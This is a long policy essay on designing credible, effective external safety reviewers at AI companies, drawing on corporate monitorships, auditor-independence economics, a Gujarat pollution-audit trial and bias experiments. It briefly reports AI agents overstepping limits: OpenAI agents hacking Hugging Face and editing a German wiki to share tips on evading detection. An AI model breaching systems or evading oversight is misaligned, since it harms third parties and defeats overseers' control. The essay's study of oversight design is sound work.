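# Making externally appointed safety reviewers at AI companies credible and effective

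## What external safety reviewers are and why AI companies are appointing them

An external reviewer is a person or organisation from outside a company who examines its conduct or the safety of its products. Banks, drug makers and carmakers have had such reviewers for decades, often because a prosecutor or regulator insisted, and there is a record of how well they have worked. In 2026 some of the companies building the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began to let outsiders investigate their security incidents and work inside their offices. They did so largely voluntarily, and so recently that there is little record of how well it works at AI companies.

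A review can uncover faults and lead the company to correct them, but it can also lend a troubled company the good name of a respected outsider while the faults remain. The two look much the same from outside, since in both cases experts spend some months at the company and then issue a report. The question is which arrangements make a review uncover and correct faults rather than mainly protect a reputation.

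### Five kinds of reviewer

Writers on AI use "monitor", "auditor", "assessor" and "evaluator" almost interchangeably, but the jobs differ in who appoints the reviewer, for how long, and with what power. AI companies also use the terms loosely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the groups it agreed to let in during November 2026 "embedded assessors". An assessor in the older sense works under a regulator's order, which these groups do not.

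Among external reviewers, corporate monitors have the strongest official backing. A monitor, usually a lawyer with a team, is appointed under a settlement or court order to check that a company carries out reforms it has agreed to. The appointment lasts for a set period, commonly two or three years in the United States. Monitors interview staff, read internal documents, visit sites and recommend changes. They cannot fine anyone or run the business. Their power comes from the prosecutor, agency or judge who receives their reports and can impose serious consequences on a company that stalls.

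Many monitorships begin with a deal between a company and prosecutors. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file criminal charges but suspend them while the company meets conditions such as paying a penalty and rebuilding its compliance department. A non-prosecution agreement has similar terms, but prosecutors hold off on filing charges. If the company breaks the terms of either agreement, prosecutors can take the case to court. Some of these agreements include a monitor, but many do not.

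An assessor has the narrower task of certifying at intervals that a company meets the terms of a regulator's order. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer privacy, has relied heavily on assessors. Its orders against companies that mishandled personal data typically last twenty years and require a new assessment every two years. The company hires an outside firm, the firm compares the company's evidence with the wording of the order, and the certificate goes to the regulator. The firm may have no presence in the company between assessments.

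Listed companies must have their accounts audited by an outside firm and publish them every year, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. The company appoints the auditor, usually through its board. The auditor tests a sample of the records against published accounting standards and gives an opinion. It cannot order the managers to do anything, but it can refuse to give a clean opinion, which investors and lenders react badly to.

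Several people want to apply this model to AI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the work of AVERI, an AI auditing body launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI. AVERI's founding paper, which has 47 co-authors, defines four levels of assurance that an audit might give. AVERI also endorsed the bill that became an Illinois law in July 2026. From January 2028, that law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them. AI auditors don't yet have anything like the accountants' rulebook. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for the kind of evaluation it was commissioning. Without standards, auditors have to decide for themselves what counts as passing.

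A post-incident reviewer examines a single event and leaves once the report is done. Governments run some of these reviews under laws that let them demand evidence, as they do after air crashes. More often, the company or its board commissions the review and decides what the reviewer can see. In the most important AI case so far, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

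The embedded evaluator, the newest of the five, is an independent evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. The company invites the evaluator and can withdraw the invitation unless a law or binding contract prevents it. Some evaluators stay for a few months, while others have no fixed end date. They can mostly inspect, ask questions and, under some agreements, publish. Working so closely with the company also exposes them to capture, in which a reviewer drifts towards the interests or outlook of the company under review.

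### Credible reviews and effective ones

A review is credible if a clean result gives an outsider good reason to believe that the company is safer, and effective if it leads the company to correct what was wrong. A review can easily be one without the other. If an outside engineer spends a year in a company, finds thirty weaknesses and persuades the staff to fix all of them, her review is effective. But if her contract forbids her to publish anything, someone who hears only that the review took place learns almost nothing, since the company could have made the same announcement if the managers had ignored her. A review is credible but ineffective if a reviewer known to be independent publishes a damning report that everybody believes, but the company carries on as before because none of the report's readers has any power over the managers.

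The definition of "credible" focuses on clean results because they are easier to doubt than damning ones. A damning report from a reviewer whom the company chose and paid is fairly easy to believe, since writing it probably went against the reviewer's interests. But if the same reviewer, under the same contract, would have written a clean report even about a dangerous company, then a clean report is no evidence of whether the company is safe.

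A reviewer's effectiveness depends more on what happens after the report. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of an AI model depends partly on whether the company that built it is "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A voluntary review relies on the company's willingness to act, while a monitor reports to someone who can require it to.

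Four features of the arrangement affect both qualities. The first is selection, because whoever picks the reviewer can pick a lenient one. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem in a proposal for regulating large developers. According to The Decoder's summary, evaluators would receive ratings and a system would assign them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient auditor. A company can still choose well on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, criticises OpenAI's programme at length but calls the four organisations OpenAI chose good picks. So few groups can do this work that a company looking for a friendly reviewer may have much the same options as one looking for a competent reviewer.

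The company usually pays for the reviewer, even when the reviewer is a monitor it never wanted, so knowing who pays is not enough to distinguish a tough reviewer from a soft one. It matters at least as much who can stop the payments and whether the reviewer hopes for more work from the same client. The same Anthropic proposal would have developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. Taken literally, that is hard to do because a fee is a financial tie, so either the phrase means no ties beyond the fee or someone else has to pay the evaluator.

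A reviewer's reporting line is the person or body that receives the reviewer's findings and can act on them. For example, a reviewer might find that a company skipped a safety test to meet a launch date. If the report goes to the executive who set the date, whether anything is done depends on that executive's conscience. Directors could overrule the executive, and a regulator with legal powers could overrule the directors. Publishing the report would inform people who have no formal power over the company but can embarrass it, stop buying from it or press for a law.

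The fourth feature is access combined with freedom to publish. Reviewers need both, because the public learns nothing from findings that stay private, and reviewers who saw only what the company chose to show them may mislead people unintentionally. According to MINT Research, AVERI's founding paper argues that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information. Outsiders often cannot tell how much access a reviewer had. In a letter of 9 September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for METR and Redwood's inquiry. Companies also commonly keep a redaction right, the contractual power to remove information from a report before publication. Some such right is hard to avoid where a report could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, but readers cannot tell whether a removed passage was sensitive or merely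 embarrassing to the company.

### From remote testing to desks in the office

Until 2026, most outside evaluators of AI worked remotely, sending prompts to a model over the internet, much as any software developer might, and scoring its responses. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside laboratories secure access to early versions and let them apply their own methods. They tested whether the model could work for long stretches on its own, whether it would scheme or deceive, and how much it could help with planning laboratory experiments or with hacking. METR contributed its time-horizon test, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio contributed a test of practical virology.

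Tests of this kind can catch dangerous abilities before a release, but they don't show the tester what happens inside the company. A remote tester cannot find out whether the company's own agents misbehaved last month, whether anyone was watching the logs, or whether an engineer objected and was overruled. The events of the summer of 2026 made that gap hard to ignore. The letter from Senator Blumenthal's office quotes an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that from the outside, the Hugging Face breach looked like a warning shot, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers later found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to exchange tips on evading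 detection.

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry should slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He wrote that he had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face breach, though it did little economic damage, suggested to him what more capable agents with the same defects might do. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, then common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

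Under the first step, each leading company would let outside evaluators from an organisation such as METR work inside it indefinitely, with "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trains its models and the finished products. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," Amodei wrote, and he called on governments to make the other companies match it. His main argument was that if rivals promise one another to slow down, each needs a way to verify that the others have done so. He also conceded that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, read this as an admission that a report's length doesn't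 show how complete it is.

Nolan adds that, under the pledge, the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that they would also get desks, badges and company laptops.

Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors from the regulator sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison fits the reviewers' on-site access but not their authority. A bank supervisor works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot remove the supervisor. METR has no such authority. The tasks Amodei listed are to verify, report and help assess, and they do not include stopping a training run.

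Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied on X the same day. "Committing to having independent evaluators with employee-like access is a great idea," he wrote, "and we will do the same." *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces the full post. Of the four design features, Altman mentioned only access. He did not say who would choose or pay the evaluators, whom they would report to, or whether they could publish, but he wrote that there would be "more to share soon".

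Legislation was unlikely to settle the details soon. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) gave Congress a slim chance of passing any of the pending AI proposals that year, and President Trump dismissed the existential fears about AI as "a hoax". The companies and the evaluators therefore had to settle the details in contracts. OpenAI signed its first four on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed them but thought they fell short of what Altman had promised. Several safety researchers told NPR much the same, and complained mainly about which employees the evaluators could talk to and which internal systems they could see.

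## Theory: why a reviewer may be lenient, and how much a clean report proves

Suppose a reviewer finds a serious safety fault at a company that pays well and might hire the reviewer again next year. The reviewer may lose the client by reporting the fault. Omitting it, or describing it so mildly that no reader worries, will probably keep the client happy, but the fault may be discovered later. Economists have analysed this choice in auditing since the early 1980s, and simple arithmetic is enough to explain most of it.

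### What an honest report costs the reviewer

Let V be the value of the future business the reviewer hopes to get from the company, and d the amount by which an honest report lowers the chance of getting it. Honesty costs the reviewer dV on average. Let q be the probability that someone later exposes a lenient report, and L the reviewer's loss if that happens, such as from losing other clients or a licence, or paying damages. A lenient report costs the reviewer qL on average. For a reviewer who cares only about money, honesty pays when qL is at least dV.

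Suppose V = $20 million and d = 0.5, so that an honest report cuts the chance of reappointment from, say, 90% to 40%. Honesty then costs the reviewer an expected $10 million. If outsiders expose only one soft report in twenty (q = 0.05), L must reach $200 million before honesty pays. Many reviewers don't have that much to lose. An organisation worth $30 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from exposure is at most $1.5 million, compared with $10 million from reporting honestly, however harsh the official penalty.

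Back-checks, in which a second inspector independently repeats a sample of the reviewer's work, make exposure more likely. If they raise q to 0.2, the necessary L drops to $50 million. Having a third party assign reviewers to companies does more, because an honest report then barely affects the reviewer's future business. This pushes d towards zero, so even a small L is enough. But d stays above zero if the company can reward a lenient reviewer in some other way, such as with a consulting contract.

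The idea that a client has this kind of hold over its auditor comes from two 1981 papers by DeAngelo, which *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises and criticises. DeAngelo assumed that an audit costs more in the first year, while the auditor is still learning the client's business. Competing auditors bid below cost to win the client and make the money back from later fees, so an auditor loses money if the client drops it early. But the auditor's other clients act as a "collateral bond", because they might leave if they learned that it had cheated. DeAngelo concluded that large firms, which have more clients to lose, would be more independent.

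Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown the learning costs were significant, and that auditors kept their clients for about 20 years on average, long enough to recover an early discount. They also thought it extreme to assume that an auditor caught cheating would lose every other client.

Still, the spread of a reviewer's income matters, and *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) treats it as the key private incentive for good auditing. Some evidence suggests that concern for reputation can outweigh the incentive to please a large client. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) reports that among companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to issue warnings about survival to their larger clients than to their smaller ones. In the model's terms, a larger client raises V, but its collapse would also attract more attention, which raises q and L. An AI evaluator has less of this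 protection than an accounting firm because only a few companies build the most capable models.

Reviewers have motives besides money. An auditor who hides a known error commits fraud, and Simunic and Stein argue that the prospect of jail or a lost licence probably outweighs any concern about fees. AI evaluators have no licence to lose, but many presumably care about safety for its own sake, and a reviewer who cares enough will report a fault whatever the consequences. However, outsiders can't see how much a reviewer cares.

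Non-profit funding reduces V but doesn't eliminate it. If donors cover all the costs, the evaluator has no fees to lose, but it still needs access to unreleased models, internal logs and staff, which only the company can give. Without that access it has less to publish and less to show its donors, so a company that can withdraw its invitation at any time keeps some hold over it. A fixed term would weaken that hold. So would a rule that the company must announce and explain any early dismissal, since dismissing a reviewer just after a damning report looks bad.

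### Bias that the reviewer does not notice

The argument so far assumes that the reviewer knows about the fault and decides whether to report it. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) argues that bias usually starts earlier, while the auditor is still weighing the evidence. An auditor who would never knowingly sign a false statement may still read an ambiguous document in the client's favour and sincerely believe that reading. The paper draws on laboratory experiments in which people assigned to one side of a legal dispute judged it in that side's favour, even when paid to be accurate. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) also found that affiliation swayed people's private judgments as well as their public statements.

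Bazerman and colleagues think the auditor's situation makes this bias worse. A harsh report immediately hurts people the auditor knows, while a soft one hurts unknown investors later. Companies tend to deteriorate gradually, so the auditor gets used to each small lapse. Accounting standards are often vague enough to support the convenient answer, and people easily convince themselves that it is right. Much of this applies at least as strongly to an embedded evaluator, who sees the company's engineers every day and works in a field with hardly any agreed standards.

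If they are right, heavier penalties will do little. The threat of losing L deters only a reviewer who knows that the report is soft, because one who believes it is accurate doesn't expect anyone to expose it. Bazerman and Loewenstein made this point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, urging it to "forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions" and remove the conflicts of interest instead. The 1997 article had listed ways to do so, including having outside bodies appoint auditors or set their fees, making companies change auditors periodically, and banning audit firms from selling other services to the companies they audit. Back-checks should also help, because a second inspector with no stake in the client can catch an honest oversight as well as a deliberate omission.

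"Impossibility" is too strong, though. The journal ran the 1997 article as an opinion piece, and the experiments it relied on most studied people playing litigants, not trained auditors at work. The finding that larger distressed clients got more warnings also counts against the view that auditors always follow their self-interest. One critic, Nelson, argued that reformers should trust the profession and collect more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. A more cautious conclusion is that a reviewer's honesty does not show that the review is unbiased.

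### How much doubt a clean report removes

Whether a reviewer hides a fault or fails to see it, the reader gets the same clean report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much that report is worth. Let p be the chance of a serious fault before the review, and r the chance that the reviewer finds and reports a fault if there is one. Assume that the reviewer never reports a fault that isn't there. The chance that a company with a clean report has a serious fault is then

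p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].

It is easier to follow with 100 companies, 30 of which have a serious fault.

| Reviewer | Faulty companies reported | Clean reports | Clean reports that miss a fault | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and reports 80% of faults | 24 | 76 | 6 | about 8% |
| Finds 80% but suppresses half of those | 12 | 88 | 18 | about 20% |
| Can find nothing | 0 | 100 | 30 | 30% |

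A clean report from the reviewer in the bottom row is uninformative, even if the reviewer is honest, because the reader's doubt stays at 30%.

Simunic and Stein use the same formula for financial audits. They leave out false alarms because, they argue, an auditor who sees a worrying sign will keep testing until the matter is clear. The assumption makes little difference here. If the reviewer wrongly faulted one sound company in ten, the 8% would become 9%.

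The starting probability matters much more. If a company has just had a serious incident, a reader might put the chance of a deeper fault at 60%. A clean report from the best reviewer in the table would lower that to 23%.

Access largely determines what share of the faults a reviewer finds, and independence largely determines what share of those findings reach the reader. Multiplying the two shares gives r. A reviewer who finds 80% of the faults and reports half of them has an r of 40%, and so does a completely independent reviewer whose access is so poor that they find only 40%. Effort should therefore go to the weaker factor. For the reviewer who suppresses half the findings, perfect access would lower the remaining doubt only from 20% to about 18%, while reporting every finding would lower it to 8%.

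Readers rarely know r, so they judge by the reviewer's reputation. In one of Simunic and Stein's examples, readers initially see a 50% chance of a material error and believe that the auditor catches 99% of such errors. After a clean opinion, they put the remaining chance at 1%. But this time the auditor has done a weaker audit that catches only 90%, so the true chance is 9%. Publishing the auditor's methods doesn't solve the problem, since readers can't check that the auditor followed them. A respected AI evaluator could mislead people in the same way if a restrictive contract lowered its r, because readers would still assume a high r from its reputation.

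Safety also depends on the third link, correction. Suppose the best reviewer in the table reports 24 faulty companies and half of them fix the problem. Then 18 of the original 30 faults remain. The same number remain if the reviewer suppresses half the findings and the companies fix everything reported. But in the first case, the public at least knows which 12 companies were told of a fault and did not fix it.

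Companies may object, correctly, that a reviewer can leave a finding out of the public report and still get it fixed by raising it privately. If the companies fixed every fault that the reviewer in the middle row left out, the chance of a fault after a clean report would be about 7%, compared with 20% if they fixed none. Readers of the report can't tell which has happened, so a company that wants credit for private corrections needs some way to prove it made them.

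A company may want a strict reviewer because a credible review can raise what others will pay. Simunic and Stein illustrate this with the owner of a small firm who wants to sell half of it. The accounts show $10,000 a year in cash, which would make the firm worth $100,000, but the buyer sees a 30% chance that the true figure is $8,000 and the firm is worth only $80,000. Weighting the two values by their odds gives a price of $47,000 for half. But if a credible audit could prove the accounts accurate, an owner with accurate accounts would refuse that price and only owners with false accounts would accept it, so the buyer offers $40,000 for half of an unaudited firm. A $3,000 audit that cuts the doubt to 10% raises the offer to $47,500, so the honest owner is willing to pay for it. The argument applies to AI companies only where doubt about their safety puts them at a disadvantage. If customers,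 insurers and governments treat reviewed and unreviewed developers alike, a developer gains little by choosing the stricter reviewer.

### Monitors who do too much

A corporate monitor has much less to fear from the company. Khanna and Dickinson (2007), in *The Corporate Monitor*, examined 25 settlements that required some continuing outside supervision and found none that gave the company an explicit way to replace the monitor. The company usually paid the monitor by the hour and covered the cost of assistants and office space. The lack of a way to replace the monitor protects the monitor from pressure to be lenient, but it also means the company can't stop the work it pays for.

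Khanna and Dickinson use an example to show why neither common form of pay works well. A company can follow plan A, which would earn $10 million, or plan B, which would earn $50 million. Both are lawful, but establishing that takes $2 million of effort for A and $4 million for B. A monitor on a fixed fee bears the cost of that effort and so prefers A, although B is better for the shareholders and for society. If the company covers all the costs, the monitor will check both plans, but may then spend $100 million on unnecessary inquiries. Khanna and Dickinson also describe "scope creep", in which the monitor and the company disagree about how far the job extends, often because the settlement was vague. Their impression is that the monitor usually wins these disputes.

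Extra work finds extra faults, so padding can be hard to distinguish from thoroughness. Suppose that doubling a review's budget raises the share of faults found and reported from 80% to 85%. In the earlier example, the doubt left by a clean report would fall from 8% to 6%. That might be worth paying for at a company whose product could kill people, but probably not at one that had misfiled its export forms. A monitor who earns more by finding more also has a reason to treat trivial lapses as serious, so readers should discount a damning report from such a monitor.

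A monitor's chances of future work depend largely on the government agency, which has a strong say in appointments. Khanna and Dickinson think this could encourage good work if agencies choose monitors for their skill, but not if they choose them for their connections. They recommend settlements that define the monitor's tasks precisely and let the company take disputes to the agency. They also recommend that monitors with real power over the business owe shareholders legal duties that courts can enforce.

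### When a monitor is worth imposing

Khanna and Dickinson would try fines first, because a fine only moves money from one party to another, while a monitor takes time and interferes with the business. A large enough fine should also lead the company to hire its own compliance expert. They see a case for a monitor when the harm is so large, or the company so close to insolvency, that fines can't go high enough. They also see one when a monitor paid by the company frees the agency to pursue other cases. They don't think repeat offending alone justifies a monitor, since the earlier fine may have been too low.

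Arlen and Kahan (2017), in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution*, argue that prosecutors should write monitors and other reforms into settlements only where a company suffers from "policing agency costs", meaning that its managers gain personally from weak internal controls even though the company loses. Suppose a company is expanding into a country where bribery is common, and its executives will soon retire with bonuses that depend on this year's sales. Weak controls would raise their bonuses, and they would be gone by the time the company was fined. A bigger fine on the company wouldn't deter them, but a monitor who reports to prosecutors would take over some of the oversight from them.

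On this view, prosecutors should generally not impose a monitor on a company with a controlling shareholder, because that shareholder would bear much of any fine and can overrule the managers. They should also usually not impose one where the managers investigated and reported the wrongdoing in good faith, or where new owners or managers have since removed the problem. Arlen (2016) goes further in *Prosecuting Beyond the Rule of Law*, arguing that prosecutors' wide discretion to impose such reforms is inconsistent with the rule of law.

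Arlen and Kahan disagree with Khanna and Dickinson about companies that are too poor to pay an adequate fine. A company will spend C on compliance if P × F is at least C, where F is the fine and P is the chance of having to pay it. This condition has the same form as the reviewer's, which compares qL and dV. If good compliance costs $10 million and the company pays only when harm occurs and someone traces it, P might be 0.02, and the fine would have to be $500 million. If a regulator can also punish weak controls before any harm occurs, P might rise to 0.2, and a $50 million fine would be enough. Arlen and Kahan accept that poorer companies need a rule that allows this earlier punishment. But because regulators can identify these companies in advance from their balance sheets, Arlen and Kahan would apply the rule to all of them, not just those that prosecutors have already caught.

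That argument applies well to AI, where a serious accident could cost more than any developer can pay. It favours a standing duty on all large developers, like the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, over appointing a monitor only after a company has had a disaster. It also weakens the exception for controlling shareholders, because an owner who can lose no more than the company still has too little reason to prevent harm many times larger than its value.

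Arlen and Kahan, like Khanna and Dickinson, were writing about reviewers whom the government imposes. Khanna and Dickinson asked why companies don't hire monitors voluntarily if monitors prevent violations. They suggested that fines might be too low, that companies might not know the benefits, or that not every company needs a monitor. AI companies have now invited outside evaluators in. But an invited evaluator who reports only to managers does not solve the problem Arlen and Kahan described if those managers gain from weak safeguards, as they might in a race to release the next model.

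## Experiments that changed who chooses and pays the auditor

In theory, reviewers should report more faults once the companies they review stop choosing and paying them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of this idea on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The four economists ran the trial with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. They randomly chose which factories got the reform and had a second team remeasure the pollution to check the auditors' reports.

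### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Gujarat High Court has required plants likely to pollute heavily to commission an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. A plant that filed no audit risked closure.

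Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). But plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

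The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The old rules continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class, back-checked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen.

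In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late that year the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old rules. The results of these checks did not affect anyone's pay and never reached the regulator.

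The old system was about as bad as people had said. Auditors working under it reported that 7% of airborne dust readings were above the legal limit, while back-checks found 59%. The auditors put 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. The back-checks also found more very clean readings than the auditors had reported, so some auditors had apparently written down a passing number without measuring, even at plants that would have passed easily.

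The table covers all the pollutants. Its first two rows come from Duflo and colleagues' estimates. The last row follows from them by Bayes' rule, assuming auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it wasn't.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
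| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really above it | about 34% | about 8% |

Under the old system, a clean reading was very weak evidence of compliance. It lowered the probability that a plant had really broken the limit from 44% to 34%. Under the reform, it lowered that probability from 38% to 8%. In terms of the earlier model, auditors found and reported about 86% of violations, up from about 35%. The reform cut false reports of compliance by roughly 80% and the excess of readings just under the limit by 69%. Some falsification continued. For dust, 39% of the reformed auditors' readings still fell in the narrow band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

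Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system, so better auditors signing up for the reform can't explain the change.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants in the reformed system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants combined. Nearly all of the cut was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

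The pollution result is less certain than the result on honesty. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had a record of violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because the regulator rarely punished the others severely. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. An accurate report therefore put the dirtiest plants at much greater risk of punishment than the rest. More honest auditing made all the reviews credible, but they were effective only where the regulator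 was prepared to act on the findings.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The trial tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks as a package, with the bonus added later. There were too few plants to test each part separately, so the results don't show whether it matters more who chooses the reviewer or who pays. This limits their use to companies and legislators, who may be willing to change only one of the two.

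There are some clues about what each part of the reform did. The pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants fell through the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The bonus seems to have caused the rise, but it wasn't assigned at random, and something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that back-checks work on their own. Auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent surprise back-check at one of them.

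Auditing firms that earned the higher fee at reformed plants still reported far more compliance at their other plants, so extra income alone did not make them honest. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Back-checks do little while plants can still hire auditors known for leniency. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. If they are right, a company that adopts only one part should not expect results like Gujarat's.

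### Whether the reform lasted and spread

Gujarat adopted most of the package. According to a 2019 summary by 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial, the regulator approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, with random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL adds that software introduced in March 2015 assigns the auditors automatically, so neither auditors nor officials can influence which auditor a plant gets. The plants still pay, but at a fixed rate. Neither account specifies that the new scheme kept the accuracy bonus.

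Both organisations were involved in the trial. They document the adoption of rules, but neither gives figures on how accurate the audits have been since 2015. Such figures matter because Duflo and colleagues warned that the gains might fade after two years if, for example, the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

Other authorities have copied parts of the reform. The national clean-air programme of 2018 encouraged other Indian states to adopt Gujarat's scheme, and the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the trial in guidance on independent verification. India's Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require a "random assignment method" for matching auditors to projects across the country. However, the rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks,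 which sounds like the old arrangement. They require a designated agency to monitor auditors' performance, but not to repeat any set share of their measurements.

*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis on the legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. The environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said in June 2026 that a complete process and rules were in place, according to the news agency ANI's *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). Random assignment seems to spread more easily than back-checks, perhaps because a lottery costs almost nothing to run.

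### Bias in the laboratory

Bazerman and colleagues were worried about auditors who sincerely reach the convenient conclusion. The Gujarat pollution readings provide little evidence about this, because an auditor who invented a dust reading knew it was false. The three experiments by Moore and colleagues come closer to testing it.

In one experiment, 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half were told that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. When the auditors worked out their own figures, the two groups differed in the same direction, but chance could explain the gap.

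Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the auditors had good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias". A line of text about who had hired them was enough to produce the effect, even though no real fees were at stake.

The other two experiments tested whether paying for accuracy removes the bias. Each used 112 members of the public, mostly in their twenties, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. Everyone read the same description of a company for sale. The agents first advised their own side on the price. Then they gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned $3 if it fell within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on.

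In the second experiment, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. If the reward had worked, the two averages would have been about the same. The agents had little idea how much their roles had affected their estimates. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but they averaged $4.2 million below the professors.

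It made no clear difference whether agents received a flat fee, a share of their side's gains or the hope of future business. But with only 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't prove that pay is harmless.

The third experiment gave every agent a flat fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. The gap persisted, at $16.5 million versus $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million, and agents who did meet them by $3.5 million, though this difference could also be due to chance. Overconfidence was common. Of all the agents, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

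These results should be discounted somewhat, because the reward was only three dollars and no participant risked jail or a ruined career. The agents also had to argue for one side before they judged, which an auditor is not supposed to do, but that makes the experiments more relevant to embedded evaluators. An evaluator who spends months helping engineers improve a safety system and then has to judge whether it is good enough is in much the same position. The agents in the third experiment had no say in which client they served and were paid a flat fee by the experimenters, an arrangement much like that of the Gujarat auditors, but they were still biased. So independent appointment and fixed pay may not be enough if part of the reviewer's job is to help the company.

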